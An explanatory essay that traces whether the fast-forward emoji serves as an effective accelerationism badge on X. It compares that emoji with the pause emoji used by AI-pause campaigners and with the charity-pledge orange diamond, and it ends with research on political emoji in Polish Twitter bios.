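# The fast-forward emoji ⏩ as a badge of effective accelerationism

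## What does ⏩ beside a name on X stand for?

Beside a user's name on X (formerly Twitter), the fast-forward emoji ⏩ can be a badge of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, especially artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible. The emoji shows the double triangle from the button that speeds up a tape or video. The pause emoji, ⏸️, matches what some of the movement's opponents want AI developers to do.

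The evidence for the emoji is much thinner than the evidence for the written tag, "e/acc". *Tech Strikes Back*, an article in The New Atlantis, lists the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, among the technology figures who took an interest in the movement. It reports that some of those figures add "e/acc" to their display names and bios "as a sign of solidarity". No known report shows Andreessen or Tan using ⏩. The tag and the emoji may well mean the same thing to a person who uses both, but evidence that someone uses one doesn't show that they use the other.

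### The quarrel behind the buttons

E/acc began on Twitter in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members worry about AI. Verdon said he was motivated by friends who worked on powerful technologies and were depressed because everyone told them they were bad people. He recalled thinking, "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose quoted the remarks in a piece that DT Next reprinted as *The Automation Race*.

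The movement's supporters generally oppose regulating AI because they think people learn what a new technology does by building and using it, so early rules mostly prevent that learning. They also argue that delay forfeits benefits. They generally consider the risk of AI wiping out humanity negligible, and add that if it were real, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a central regulator could. Andreessen made a broader case against regulation in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. 404 Media, in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, summarises it as an argument that regulation has stagnated and demoralised human ingenuity.

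The case for acceleration depends most on its view about extinction. Someone who thinks there is even a modest chance of catastrophe can agree that people learn by building and that delay does harm, and still want to pause.

Someone who wants to "go faster" may still care about the risks. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, complained about posts claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The New Atlantis reports that he considered such "reliability engineering" valuable and wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *the slow death of the accelerationist* wondered whether e/acc had ever been more than a demand for an unregulated technology sector. Either description could fit a person with ⏩ in their name, so the emoji is limited evidence of their policy views.

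The opposing pause button has a clearer history. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to immediately pause development of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also asked for new systems of auditing, certification and monitoring. More than a thousand people signed at the start, including Elon Musk, AI research pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque.

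Researchers and hobbyists had worried about advanced AI for decades before the letter turned that worry into a one-word public demand, "pause," with a threshold and a minimum length.

PauseAI, a campaign group that also started in 2023, took the word "pause" for its name. Its self-description is reproduced on the *PauseAI* page of LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. The group describes itself as a community of volunteers, coordinated by a non-profit, that informs the public, talks to decision-makers and organises protests. It wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI until such AI is safe, while the 2023 letter appealed first to the labs and asked for a pause of at least six months.

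By April 2025 the opposition between the two camps was familiar enough for a LessWrong writer to title a post "PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides". In November 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) still described accelerationists and "safetyists" as different factions, but reported that people from both had signed the same statement against the AI company Anthropic.

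E/acc was ten months old when the open letter appeared. ⏩ would suit a movement with "acceleration" in its name even without an opponent, but ⏩ as a reply to ⏸️ makes most sense after "pause" had become a slogan. This interpretation of the pair doesn't establish when a supporter first used ⏩.

### Where a badge can sit

An X profile has three places for words about oneself, and they differ in who sees them.

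The display name is the changeable name in bold above each post, while the handle is the unique address that begins with @. The display name is the most useful place for a badge meant to show which side a user is on, because it appears with every post and reply. A stranger who comes across the user only once, deep in an argument about AI policy, sees the allegiance before reading the reply. If the badge were in the bio, the short self-description on the profile page, only people curious enough to open the profile would see it.

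Handles are a poor place for either badge. X accepts only letters, digits and underscores there, which rules out ⏩ and also the slash in "e/acc". A supporter could drop the slash and register something ending in "eacc", but changing a handle carries a risk that changing a display name does not. In August 2023 Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, changed hers from Lindayacc to LindayaX to support the company's new name. Within moments, as Morris (2023), in *Twitter CEO Linda Yaccarino changed her username to ‘LindayaX.’*, reported, a troll had claimed "lindayaccs". (The "acc" in her old handle came from her surname, a small warning to anyone who thinks of hunting for accelerationists by searching handles.)

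The e/acc movement started on X, and the people who build AI still argue there. Axios, in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, described X in September 2026 as something like a live group chat for Silicon Valley's AI obsessives, where model releases, research papers and resignations circulate before the rest of the media catches up. Its main example was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who announced his resignation on X with a thread about his safety concerns, in a post that drew more than 100 million views. In a conversation that large, most readers do not know most of the people replying, and a mark beside the name is about the only context they get.

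The same report explains why not to generalise from X to the public. AI enthusiasts are a tiny part of X's users, and X is no longer clearly the largest network of its kind. In January 2026, Meta's rival service Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users, compared with X's 125 million. A badge could be common among people who argue about AI on X and still be unknown to nearly everyone else on the site.

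### Two characters in Unicode

Both camps took their symbols from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character so that a message typed on one device displays properly on another. The non-profit Unicode Consortium maintains the standard.

In Unicode, ⏩ is U+23E9 and ⏸ is U+23F8. Their formal names describe only their shapes. The Unicode Consortium's code chart, *Miscellaneous Technical* (2025), lists ⏩ as "black right-pointing double triangle", with the alias "fast forward", and ⏸ as "double vertical bar", with the alias "pause". ("Black" here means filled in; the colour depends on the device.) The chart groups such characters under "User interface symbols". A proposal on the Unicode Consortium's site, written before either character had a number, noted that media controls in software copy the buttons on physical players, so the comparison with a tape deck is literal.

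The fast-forward symbol ⏩ joined Unicode before the pause symbol ⏸. It was added in version 6.0 in October 2010, along with hundreds of other symbols that people, especially in Japan, were already using on mobile phones. The Unicode Consortium's press release, *Unicode 6.0* (2010), gives fast-forward as an example. The pause symbol followed in version 7.0, which the Consortium's *Announcing The Unicode Standard, Version 7.0* (2014) dates to 16 June 2014. That announcement mentions about 250 new emoji without listing them all, but a copy of Unicode's data file in Android's *emoji data* confirms that ⏸ was among the version 7.0 characters.

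Devices normally draw ⏩ as a colourful emoji, but the pause symbol, U+23F8, is plain text by default and becomes the emoji ⏸️ when an invisible second character, U+FE0F, follows it. Anyone who counts pause badges by searching for only one of these two forms will miss some.

⏩ had been available for more than eleven years when Beff Jezos announced e/acc, and people had found plenty of uses for it.

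### What ⏩ proves on its own

Most of those uses have nothing to do with AI. Emojipedia's *Fast-Forward Button* entry gives the main one as fast-forwarding video tapes, CDs and digital media. Emoji List's *Fast-Forward Button Emoji* adds the looser sense of moving ahead quickly or skipping something. Another emoji guide, *Fast-forward Button*, gives more conversational examples, in which a viewer skips a boring scene, a user finds a conversation tedious, and someone urges a friend to hurry up. People use the pause sign just as flexibly, to announce a break or to tell someone to drop a subject, according to the companion entry, *Pause Button*.

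⏩ can also express impatience, which can be hard to distinguish from the political meaning. A user who answers a long post about AI risk with ⏩ might be expressing support for e/acc, or might just be bored by the post.

An emoji in a display name looks more deliberate than one in a message, but people also decorate their names for reasons unrelated to ideology. *AaronGustafson's Twitter Archive* (Gustafson, 2022) includes a November 2022 repost warning verified users that they would be stuck forever with any Halloween emoji they had not yet removed from their names. A podcaster, video editor or sprinter could likewise use ⏩ without meaning to signal support for effective accelerationism.

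Marta Quill, an invented user who posts about AI, could appear as "Marta Quill ⏩", "Marta Quill e/acc" or "Marta Quill e/acc ⏩".

How strongly ⏩ alone suggests that someone supports e/acc depends on how common the emoji is among supporters compared with everyone else. In a made-up group of 10,000 accounts that discuss AI, 500 belong to supporters. If 4 per cent of supporters put ⏩ in their names, that gives 20 accounts. If 0.4 per cent of the other 9,500 use it for unrelated reasons, that gives 38. An account with the emoji then has a 20 in 58 chance of belonging to a supporter, or about 34 per cent. This is well above the 5 per cent for a random account in the group, but still below half. If only 0.04 per cent of the others use it, the chance rises to about 84 per cent. No known survey gives the real rates, so a confident reading of ⏩ alone relies on a guess about them.

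"Marta Quill e/acc" is much easier to interpret, since "e/acc" has hardly any other use. If 20 per cent of supporters, or 100 accounts, write it in their names, and about five outsiders write it as a joke or a parody, the chance that Marta is a supporter is around 95 per cent. She might still be mocking the movement, but a glance at her posts would usually show whether she is. This version of her name is no evidence about what ⏩ means, though, and even a thousand profiles like it would show only that the written tag was popular.

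When Marta's name includes both the written tag and ⏩, the tag provides nearly all the evidence of what Marta believes. It also makes "accelerate" the most plausible meaning of the emoji. This is the most useful of the three names for finding out whether ⏩ is an e/acc badge, because it shows the symbol and the allegiance in the same person. But it only shows how Marta uses ⏩. Reading the emoji the same way when it appears without the tag on a stranger's name would require evidence that many people pair the two, and that few people with no interest in e/acc use ⏩.

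## When did e/acc supporters start marking their profiles, and did Marc Andreessen spread ⏩?

The founders of e/acc added "e/acc" to their display names around the end of May 2022, almost as soon as they had named the movement. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had it on their profiles by early September 2023. No known dated image shows either man's profile with ⏩.

### A suffix older than the movement

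The "/acc" ending came from earlier accelerationists, whose ideas derive mostly from the British philosopher Nick Land's theories about capitalism and the collapse of societies. According to *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, the early camps on Twitter called themselves left/acc, right/acc and u/acc (for "unconditional"). The prefix told other users which kind of accelerationist someone was. The New Atlantis dates the popularity of the word "accelerationism" to around 2017, and quotes the political scientist Samo Burja complaining in 2022 that it had become a buzzword. The "e" in "e/acc" followed the same pattern and also made the pun on EA.

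The earliest exchange that Know Your Meme found is from 31 May 2022. A user called @creatine_cycle wrote, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and @zestular, who was part of the group, replied with its name. The Free Press traces the movement to a late-night conversation that month between Beff Jezos and Bayeslord in a live audio room on Twitter Spaces.

Also on 31 May, @zestular published a newsletter defining the new philosophy and explaining that it was neither effective altruism nor right/acc. It reproduced posts by the other two founders, whose display names appear as "bayeslord (e/acc)" and "Beff Jezos - e/acc". These are the oldest known examples of the tag in a display name.

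### Why old posts are poor evidence

X shows an account's current display name on all of its posts. If a user adds ⏩ to her name today, it also appears on her posts from 2021, and if she later removes it, it disappears from all of them. A screenshot taken in 2026 of a post from 2022 therefore shows the user's name in 2026.

Dating a badge requires a record of the profile name from the time. The best evidence is a timestamped copy of the profile in a web archive. A screenshot also works if something in it shows when it was taken. A post quoted in an article works too, if the article kept the original name instead of loading the current one from X.

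The 2022 examples are fairly reliable. The image of @creatine_cycle's announcement has "2m" beside it, so someone took it two minutes after he posted. His display name also included "SF 05/18 - 06/04", evidently the dates of a stay in San Francisco, which few people would leave up for long. The newsletter's copy of the Beff Jezos post shows only one retweet and three likes, which suggests it was made soon after he posted. His handle there is @BasedBeff, but in an image of one of his posts from December 2022 it is @BasedBeffJezos. When someone changes their handle, the new one also appears on their earlier posts, so the images with the shorter handle must come from before the change.

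The exact day supporters started marking their profiles is unclear. The name "bayeslord (e/acc)" appears above a post dated 30 May, the day before @zestular's reply naming the philosophy. Bayeslord may already have had the tag, or he may have added it the next day, in time for it to appear in the newsletter.

Neither founder's name has ⏩ in it, but the text that goes with these images is a rough transcription, garbled in places, that could have lost an emoji.

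### From a group joke to investors' profiles

For most of 2022, e/acc had a tiny audience. The Free Press reported that the first audio chats drew fewer than ten people. In June a user posted a mock e/acc flag, with small stars for technology, the market, alignment and "poasting", which had 211 likes ten months later. By October "e/acc" was being used to describe people, as when another user complained about "an e/acc guy" who had cornered him at a meetup. In March 2023 the musician Grimes suggested "A/acc", for "aligned acceleration", in a post that got more than 760,000 views. By December 2023 the audio chats were drawing up to 10,000 listeners.

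Those figures measure attention, and nobody seems to have counted the profiles. The closest thing to a count is the impression of Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, who told Santiago Cortés for her essay *E/acc rising* (about December 2023) that he had noticed the label on more and more Twitter profiles a few months earlier. Santiago Cortés found that many of these accounts belonged to well-connected people in Silicon Valley, but many more belonged to ordinary users. She quotes a Twitter joke that called the labels "pronouns for tech people".

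The press had begun writing about the tag in technology leaders' profiles by July 2023. On 7 September, The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) described it as popping up in user profiles and named Andreessen and Tan among those who had added it. Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, the Forbes article that identified Verdon, wrote that the two men and "several dozen other Silicon Valley luminaries" had begun aligning with the movement. That claim is looser, because people can align with a movement without adding the tag to their profiles. The New Atlantis lists three more people, the Notion co-founder Chris Prucha, the Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill, but reports only that "some" of those on its list used the tag, so it is unclear which of them did.

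Andreessen and Tan, the two best-known adopters, probably put the tag in different places. The Free Press reported that Andreessen's was in his bio. The newsletter FutureParty, a weaker source, reported that Tan's was in his display name. Santiago Cortés mentions both bios and display names but doesn't specify which man used which. If Andreessen used the tag only in his bio, most people who read his posts would have learned about it from the press. Tan also had a financial tie to the movement as an investor in Verdon's startup, Extropic.

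### What Andreessen did for the tag

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, at least three weeks after the Irish Times reported the tag on his profile. The manifesto, about 5,200 words in 15 sections, opens with the claim that "We are being lied to" about technology taking jobs and degrading society. Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) identifies the manifesto's main target as pessimism, which Andreessen thought institutions were spreading under names like "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He also argued that slowing down AI would lead to deaths and amount to a form of murder.

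The list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism includes @BasedBeffJezos. A reader who didn't recognize the handle and looked it up would have found an account with "e/acc" in its name.

Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, gives Andreessen more credit than that. In December 2023, he called the tag a "profile badge of honour" among European founders and described the subculture as inspired by the manifesto. This can't be right as a history of e/acc, since the tag was about 16 months older than the manifesto and had appeared in newspapers before it, but it's more believable as a description of how the idea reached Europe. Peadar Coyle, a London founder and self-declared member of the e/acc community, told Smith that part of the manifesto's appeal was that someone so famous had answered the gloom about AI.

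OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, and he was back by the middle of the next week. Many people in Silicon Valley saw the firing as a fight between accelerationists and "doomers". On Sunday, Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen had posted "E/acc!" the day before. Andreessen also reposted a thread in which another founder told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot. An account named "Beff Jezos — e/acc" posted advice to make sure "your board is e/acc-friendly".

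This is Andreessen's most public endorsement of e/acc on record, and he made it in text rather than with ⏩.

Andreessen may not have kept the tag in his profile much longer. In December 2023 the Free Press wrote that he had "recently added" it to his bio. On 5 January 2024 Business Insider wrote that he had it there "at one time", which implies it was gone by then. Either he removed it around the turn of the year, or the Free Press was describing a profile that had already changed. No known report gives a reason for the removal.

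### The missing record for ⏩

The same kinds of sources offer little evidence about the emoji beyond the founders' names from 2022. The Beff Jezos name that Lichtenberg quoted in November 2023 has the tag but no ⏩. In a post from 6 May 2025, quoted in a CoinDesk article the next day, Tan's display name is simply "Garry Tan". He seems to have removed the written tag from it by then too, though he could still have had it in his bio. No similar record of Andreessen's display name has come to light, only press descriptions of his bio.

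Articles sometimes omit emoji when they quote a name. Lichtenberg's version of the Beff Jezos name has a long dash where the 2022 images have a hyphen, so someone may have edited it for print and dropped an emoji. Other articles from those months kept them. Santiago Cortés quoted a September 2023 post with a Ukrainian flag still in the writer's display name, and Baker-White printed the three flames Elon Musk used to praise Beff Jezos's memes. If ⏩ had been common on well-known accounts, it would be a little surprising if every reporter who described their profiles left it out.

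In December 2023 The Free Press described the movement's flag and its logo, an exponential curve designed by the OpenAI employee Will DePue, as well as a merchandise shop that Verdon ran. The article did not mention ⏩.

Andreessen and Tan are both documented as having added "e/acc" to their profiles, but the story that ⏩ spread through them is unsupported. It could have started with someone who remembered that famous investors had put an accelerationist badge on their profiles but misremembered which one, though that is a guess.

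This evidence doesn't prove that ⏩ was absent. The surviving captures cover only a few accounts on a few days, and hundreds of less famous supporters could have used the emoji without a journalist noticing. An archived profile from 2022 or 2023 with ⏩ next to "e/acc" would show that at least one supporter used it that early. Until one is found, there is no date for the emoji's first use as an e/acc badge and no candidate for who started it.

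### What became of the tag

Supporters and critics soon put other letters in front of the slash. By late 2023, Santiago Cortés had counted at least seven sub-labels within e/acc. That year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, for "defensive accelerationism", which would keep building technology but avoid harmful directions. Erik Kannike, an executive at an Estonian defence startup, told Smith about eu/acc, a European version that was friendlier to data-privacy law. Like left/acc and right/acc before them, the new labels kept "acc" but changed what their users wanted to accelerate, or how carefully.

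One offshoot was mog/acc, which CoinDesk covered on 7 May 2025 in *MOG Coin Rallies as Elon Musk, Garry Tan Embrace 'Mog/Acc' Identity*. "Mogging" is slang for outdoing other people, and MOG is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency built around a joke. Supporters showed their allegiance mainly by adding Pit Viper sunglasses to their profile pictures, and one built a bot that added them to anyone's picture on request. Tan and Musk both wore them. The price of MOG had risen by more than 130 per cent in 30 days, so some of the people urging others to join in had a financial reason to do it.

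Musk's sunglasses are a reason not to read too much into these badges. In January 2024, Business Insider reported that he was keeping his distance from e/acc and telling its fans to be careful with it. Sixteen months later he had an accelerationist badge on his profile, but he may just have liked the joke.

In a forecast reported in December 2023, Alexey Guzey gave e/acc until the end of 2024. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. The essay *the slow death of the accelerationist*, published on LessWrong in 2026, places the movement's peak in the summer of 2024, when a growing number of people were adding "e/acc" to their profiles. In May 2025, CoinDesk still described e/acc as a live idea and counted the investor Balaji Srinivasan among its supporters. A commenter on the LessWrong essay mentions a debate about a month earlier in which Verdon argued for e/acc and Buterin for d/acc.

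Guzey was closer to right if he meant only that the excitement would pass. According to the essay, e/acc was "for the most part, dead" by 2026, and people on Twitter and the popular technology podcasts hardly mentioned it. This is one observer's impression, not based on a count of profiles, but it is consistent with what happened to the tags of the two most famous adopters.

According to the essay, e/acc declined because announcing a belief in AI no longer set a person apart once everyone agreed that the technology mattered. The commenter thinks e/acc faded because its supporters had got what they wanted. Either way, people could drop the tag and keep their opinions, so a fall in the number of tags would be a poor measure of how many accelerationists were left.

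The latest dated evidence of what the leading adopters display is old. A January 2024 report implies that the tag was no longer in Andreessen's bio, and Tan's display name was plain in May 2025.

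## How does ⏩ compare with ⏸️ and other emoji badges?

Unlike ⏩, the pause emoji ⏸️ appears as a badge in a few preserved display names. The clearest example is "Holly Elmore ⏸️ 🔸", the name that the founder and executive director of PauseAI US used on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The orange diamond is the badge of a charity pledge, and its history is better documented than that of ⏩ or ⏸️.

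### Who uses ⏸️

Elmore's name has both symbols in a preserved copy of the EA Forum's *PauseAI* page, which lists posts about the campaign. The copy is undated, but the ages it gives for posts place it around January 2025, the earliest known date for a ⏸️ badge. Joseph Miller's essay "Why I'm doing PauseAI", dated 30 April 2024 on LessWrong, was eight months old, and the announcement of Elmore's 19 November question-and-answer session was two months old.

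Elmore may have added it well before that. The forum, much like X, shows an author's current name on old posts, so the ⏸️ beside her name on a year-old post about a protest doesn't show that she had it when she wrote the post. A page of her comments, also undated, has the same two symbols.

Four other people on the January page had no emoji in their names. They included Miller, Greg Colbourn, who argues for a moratorium on advanced AI, and "joepio", the account of Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, the main pause campaign. Colbourn has also appeared on the forum as "Greg_Colbourn ⏸️", but the date is unknown, so he may have added the emoji after January 2025 or removed it before then. Meindertsma had no ⏸️ in his name at a time when the head of PauseAI's American namesake did.

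On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, PauseAI US (2025) used the display name "PauseAI US ⏸️". The preserved copy of the account dates from 6 August 2025, the date of its newest post, or later. PauseAI US mostly used the account to ask Americans to phone their senators or New York's governor about AI bills.

None of these examples comes from X. People often use the same name on several sites, so it's plausible that some supporters of a pause had ⏸️ on X too, but no known dated record shows it there.

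PauseAI doesn't seem to have asked supporters to put ⏸️ in their names either. PauseAI's *Take action* suggests emailing politicians, joining protests, handing out flyers, buying merchandise and posting about AI risk on social media. PauseAI's *Growth strategy* begins with the advice "Be visible", because the movement can't grow if nobody sees it. A badge would suit that advice well, but no known PauseAI document asks for one.

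The best-documented users of ⏸️ also belong to PauseAI US, which PauseAI no longer backs, according to the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The discussion there includes a proposal that Elmore give the "PauseAI US" brand to the international organisation and start a group with a more polemical name. Nobody owns the Unicode character, though, so supporters of either organisation, or of neither, can go on using it. It is therefore better evidence of what someone wants than of which group they belong to.

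### Pause or stop

Media players also have a stop button (⏹️ in Unicode), which ends the film instead of keeping the viewer's place as pause does. PauseAI Global, the campaign's international federation, explicitly says it wants a pause and not a permanent stop.

Bhaimiya reported in *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology for over 20 years* that Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the open letter of March 2023 didn't go far enough. He wanted to "shut it all down" with an "indefinite and worldwide" ban. ⏹️ would fit that position better than ⏸️. But no preserved copy of Yudkowsky's X profile shows ⏹️ in his name, and there is no documented case of anyone else using it to call for a halt to AI. This lack of records is weak evidence that nobody did, since he could have had it in his name for a month without anyone saving the page.

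It's also possible that people who want a halt, as Yudkowsky does, were content with ⏸️ and never felt they needed a separate badge. Pausing and stopping are harder to tell apart in politics than on a tape deck. A pause that lasts until AI is safe would last forever if nobody worked out how to make it safe, and governments could lift an indefinite ban.

### Did one button answer the other?

⏩ and ⏸️ are both media player buttons, so people who see them beside the names of two users arguing about AI will probably read them as a pair. But they would look like a pair whichever came first, and even if neither group had the other in mind, so the resemblance can't show that accelerationists chose ⏩ as a reply to ⏸️, or the reverse.

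Supporters of a pause didn't need an opponent to arrive at ⏸️, because the button is called "pause". Accelerationists could just as well have chosen a rocket or a rising chart, and the chart would have matched the exponential curve in their logo. Their choice of a media button is a little easier to explain if they had already seen ⏸️ on the other side. This is only a slight reason to think that ⏩ was the reply, since someone in 2022 could have chosen it simply because it means "faster".

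Dates would be better evidence, but only ⏸️ has one. The ages of the two movements can't replace the missing date because, although e/acc is older than the open letter, its supporters could have started using an emoji years after they started using the written tag.

⏩ visually mirrors ⏸️, but it is not yet known whether anyone chose it for that reason. The best evidence would be a post in which a user explained adding one emoji because of the people using the other, and no such post has turned up. An archived profile from 2022 with ⏩ next to "e/acc" could hardly have been a response to the pause campaign, which didn't exist yet. If the first example dated from 2025, it could have been a reply to ⏸️, but the date alone wouldn't show that it was.

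### An emoji with a launch date

The orange diamond's history is better documented. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, introduced it on 1 July 2024. In *We're renaming the Giving What We Can Pledge*, Giving What We Can (2024) renamed the pledge the "🔸10% Pledge" and asked everyone who had taken it to add the small orange diamond to their names on social media. People on a trial pledge could add a small blue diamond, 🔹, instead.

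Giving What We Can suggested the diamonds because people kept getting the pledge's name wrong or confusing it with the Giving Pledge for billionaires, and because it wanted 10,000 pledgers by the end of the year. It hoped that people who saw several diamonds would be curious enough to look up what they meant. It also suggested that pledgers add their pledge number, which they could look up on its members page, to their bios. Later that month, its *July news* explained the diamonds to readers who were "still wondering" about the ones in their feeds.

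🔸 has a known author, a known starting date and a condition for using it. ⏩ has none of these, and ⏸️ doesn't really have them either. One person was using ⏸️ by January 2025, but that doesn't establish when it started, and nobody is known to have introduced it or set rules for it.

The most important difference for a reader is that 🔸 is meant for people who have taken a pledge, while ⏩ has no condition for use. Someone who uses 🔸 without having pledged is making a false claim about a promise, and people can check a pledge number if it's in the bio. ⏩ has no equivalent check, and a user who puts it in their name as a joke, or who wants fast AI but dislikes e/acc, isn't breaking any rule.

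The diamond was hard to understand even with an official definition. When the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman wrote about it four months after the launch, Wyatt S. replied that "no one knows what this means" and suggested defining it on Urban Dictionary, a site where users explain slang. Pat Myron later added a definition and found that the site already had others for the symbol.

### Should a cause go in a name at all?

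In *Signaling with Small Orange Diamonds* (November 2024), Kaufman explained why he was reluctant to add the diamond to his name and asked readers to change his mind. His reluctance was unexpected, since he and his wife Julia had taken the pledge and published a list of their donations, and he was on the board of Giving What We Can's American branch.

He did see a good reason to use the diamond, since generous giving is more likely to become normal if people can see others doing it. He compared it to a wedding ring, which shows that someone has made a serious commitment. A commenter called CB added that when people hide their donations, others conclude that nobody gives, so they give less themselves.

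Part of this applies to ⏩. Verdon said he started e/acc for friends who were ashamed of the technology they were building. An engineer who felt that way might feel better after seeing ⏩ or "e/acc" beside the names of people they admired, and might become more willing to speak up. At most, though, ⏩ can make an opinion seem normal. The comparison with a wedding ring doesn't apply, because ⏩ commits its user to nothing, whereas someone with 🔸 in their name has promised to give away a tenth of their income.

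Kaufman, however, had three worries. One was that any emoji in a name marked its owner as "a very online person who keeps up with fast-moving discourse", which wasn't how he wanted to come across. Alex Semendinger replied that emoji in display names were native to Twitter, where people often change their names and use them for jokes, and that they stand out more on Facebook or LinkedIn. If that's right, this worry hardly applies to ⏩ on X. E/acc came out of Twitter audio chats and memes, so probably few of its supporters minded looking very online.

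Kaufman also felt it was intrusive to bring his advocacy into unrelated conversations. One LessWrong reader of his post distinguished between attaching information to a single post and attaching it to a whole account, and found it "quite weird" to attach a cause to the account. Michael Townsend thought few people would mind, because the diamond and the idea behind it were "pretty non-offensive".

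That defence doesn't work for ⏩. Hardly anyone objects to a stranger giving money to charity, but some people who see ⏩ think that faster AI development could kill everyone. A supporter with ⏩ in their name brings that argument into unrelated conversations, such as a reply to a friend's holiday photos. Of Kaufman's three worries, this one applies most strongly to ⏩, and it applies to ⏸️ for the same reason.

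Kaufman's last worry was about having an emoji for every cause he supported. He also wanted more housing, more independence for children and more immigration, and he didn't want to end up as "Jeff Kaufman 🔸🏗👣🛝💡🌎". Elmore's name already had two emoji. Semendinger thought even Kaufman's example wouldn't look too unusual on Twitter, but suggested, as a rule of thumb, using the diamond only where you'd be happy for other people to add emoji of their own. The problem is worse for a symbol as ambiguous as ⏩, because a reader who finds it in a row of six emoji has less reason to think it stands for a political position.

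As a compromise, Kaufman added the diamond only on the EA Forum, where he knew how readers would interpret it. In a preserved copy of the discussion, the diamond appears with his name and the names of five of the twelve people who replied to him. People who join a discussion about the diamond are more likely than most to use it, so this is weak evidence of how common it is on the forum as a whole.

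An accelerationist on X can't easily copy his compromise. The EA Forum is a separate site with its own usernames, but an X account shows the same display name to everyone, whether they follow it for AI news or football. The closest an accelerationist could come is to open a second account just for arguing about AI.

Some of the people who replied to Kaufman thought he had picked the wrong place for the diamond. Camille had put it on LinkedIn and WhatsApp, where friends who had never heard of the pledge asked what it meant. Camille had never dared to raise the subject and was surprised by how supportive these friends were. William Kiely had added the diamond only to his profile on Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, after seeing it on another user's profile and learning that they gave to charity. He said everyone on the EA Forum already knew that many members gave. Kaufman answered that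 he preferred to explain his causes to outsiders in words, though he might feel differently if he were shyer.

⏩ would probably start fewer of these conversations. An orange diamond means nothing in particular to most people, so they may ask about it. Nearly everyone knows the fast-forward button, so a stranger who sees it in a name may assume they know what it means and not ask.

Devon Fritz saw little risk in trying the diamond, since anyone who regretted it could remove it. The commenter calebp objected that the effects of a norm are hard to reverse. Both points apply to ⏩. A user can delete it in seconds, but people who already think of that user as an accelerationist may not change their minds so quickly.

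## Did badges sort people into AI factions?

Nobody seems to have studied the views of people who use ⏩, so the question has no direct answer. Research on other political emoji suggests that a badge can reveal which side someone is already on. There is much less evidence that badges change how readers treat a post, and almost none that they push people further apart. All three could count as "sorting", but each needs different evidence.

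To test whether ⏩ indicates which side a person is on, a researcher would need a measure of people's views that doesn't depend on the badge, such as a survey or the accounts they follow. To test whether the emoji affects readers, the researcher could randomly assign people to see the same reply from either "Marta Quill" or "Marta Quill ⏩". A clear difference in how the two groups rated the reply would probably be due to the emoji.

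It would be hardest to show that badges push people apart. A researcher would have to follow people for months before and after they added a badge, and compare them with similar people who never added one. Otherwise, if someone's views hardened in January and they added ⏩ in February, the emoji might seem to have caused the change.

### What emoji revealed in Poland

The most detailed evidence comes from Polish Twitter. Luxmoore, Cardoso Silva and Ramaciotti (2023), in *Emoji, Language Games and Political Polarisation*, started with 334 members of parliament and their 1,288,950 followers. They dropped accounts with few followers or tweets because these might be bots. They also dropped anyone who followed fewer than three of the politicians, since some politicians are also celebrities. That left 71,884 people.

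They then placed these people on a political map using only who followed whom. Their method, correspondence analysis, puts followers close to the politicians they follow, and so close to others who follow the same ones. The map's main axis closely matched experts' left-right ratings of the parties, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 is a perfect match), though only five of the nine parties had ratings. "Left" here mostly meant socially liberal and in favour of the European Union.

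Luxmoore and colleagues divided this axis into ten groups of about equal size and looked at the emoji in each group's bios. Of the 52,914 people with a bio, 10,232 (about 19 per cent) had at least one emoji in it. The Polish flag was the most common emoji in every group, so it was almost no use for telling people's party politics. The EU flag came second in all five groups on the left, and the Christian cross was among the top five emoji in four of the five groups on the right.

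Some emoji without the obvious meaning of a flag or cross also followed the political divide. People on the right were more likely to use 💯 and 💪, and people on the left ✌️ and 🌱. The plain right arrow, ➡️, was also more common on the right, with a correlation of 0.89. The paper doesn't explain this, and an arrow in a bio may only point to a link. Still, the arrow is a useful precedent for ⏩, which also has no political meaning of its own.

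The paper misinterprets a correlation of 0.91 as a 9.1 per cent increase in use with each step to the right. A correlation measures how closely use follows political position, not how fast use rises. With only ten groups and so many emoji to test, a few will also match the political axis by chance, which may be why the Ugandan flag and the sign for Capricorn are among the ten emoji most closely associated with the left.

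The words around an emoji often made its meaning clear. In bios with 💯, the most common terms included "right" (68 times), "Polish" or "Poland" (52) and "fatherland" (20), which suggest the user's politics even without the emoji.

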